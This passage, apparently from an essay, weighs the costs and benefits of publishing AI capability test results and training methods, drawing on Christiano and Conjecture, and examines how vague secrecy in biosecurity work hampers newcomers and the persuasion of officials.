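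In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano estimates that the total benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harms, but calls this "a wild guess". No one has measured how much publishing a test improves precautions or speeds up research. He also takes the unilateralist's curse seriously, and says small groups should not act against the general view of the risk. He believes most AI safety researchers support sharing, though he cites no survey.

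Christiano's argument is stronger for test results than for ways of training better models. If a government learns that a model helps people break into computers, it can act on that without knowing how the model was trained. Someone could therefore agree with Christiano about test results and with Conjecture about training methods. Christiano and Conjecture would still disagree about news that a model can do something for the first time, because such news both warns governments and encourages competitors.

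### What vague secrecy has done to biosecurity

People who work on catastrophic biological risks have had longer to see how general caution works in practice. Secrecy has made it hard for newcomers to learn what they may discuss, though the evidence is mostly anecdotes and anonymous comments from the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on such risks.

Experienced people disagree about what is hazardous, and explaining why a detail is dangerous may reveal the detail. Newcomers therefore tend to copy the caution of senior colleagues without understanding the reasons for it. One researcher complained that many newcomers think about only a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light, although there are other promising defences that would be of little use to an attacker.

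Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. Stockpiling powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask, for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost $40 billion (80 million respirators at $500 each), and they would last only about five years. A finance minister would reasonably ask which disease could justify the expense and why ordinary masks would not be enough. Advocates of the stockpile who think the answer is too dangerous to give can only ask her to trust them. A professor sympathetic to the movement said he could not see how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

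One grant-maker replied that, besides information hazards, her organization kept things to itself because writing them up took time and because it worried about its public image and relations with donors. She thought these other obstacles would be easier to remove. Nobody has measured how much defensive work secrecy has prevented in the field, or how many dangerous ideas it has kept from people who would have used them.

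Critics of the secrecy have suggested a hotline for newcomers, a closed forum and a manual explaining what not to discuss. The manual would help most if it gave reasons and examples, but its writers would then have to decide which dangers they could safely describe. They could probably use papers whose hazards are already well known, such as the 2011 bird flu studies, to show which details worried reviewers and why.
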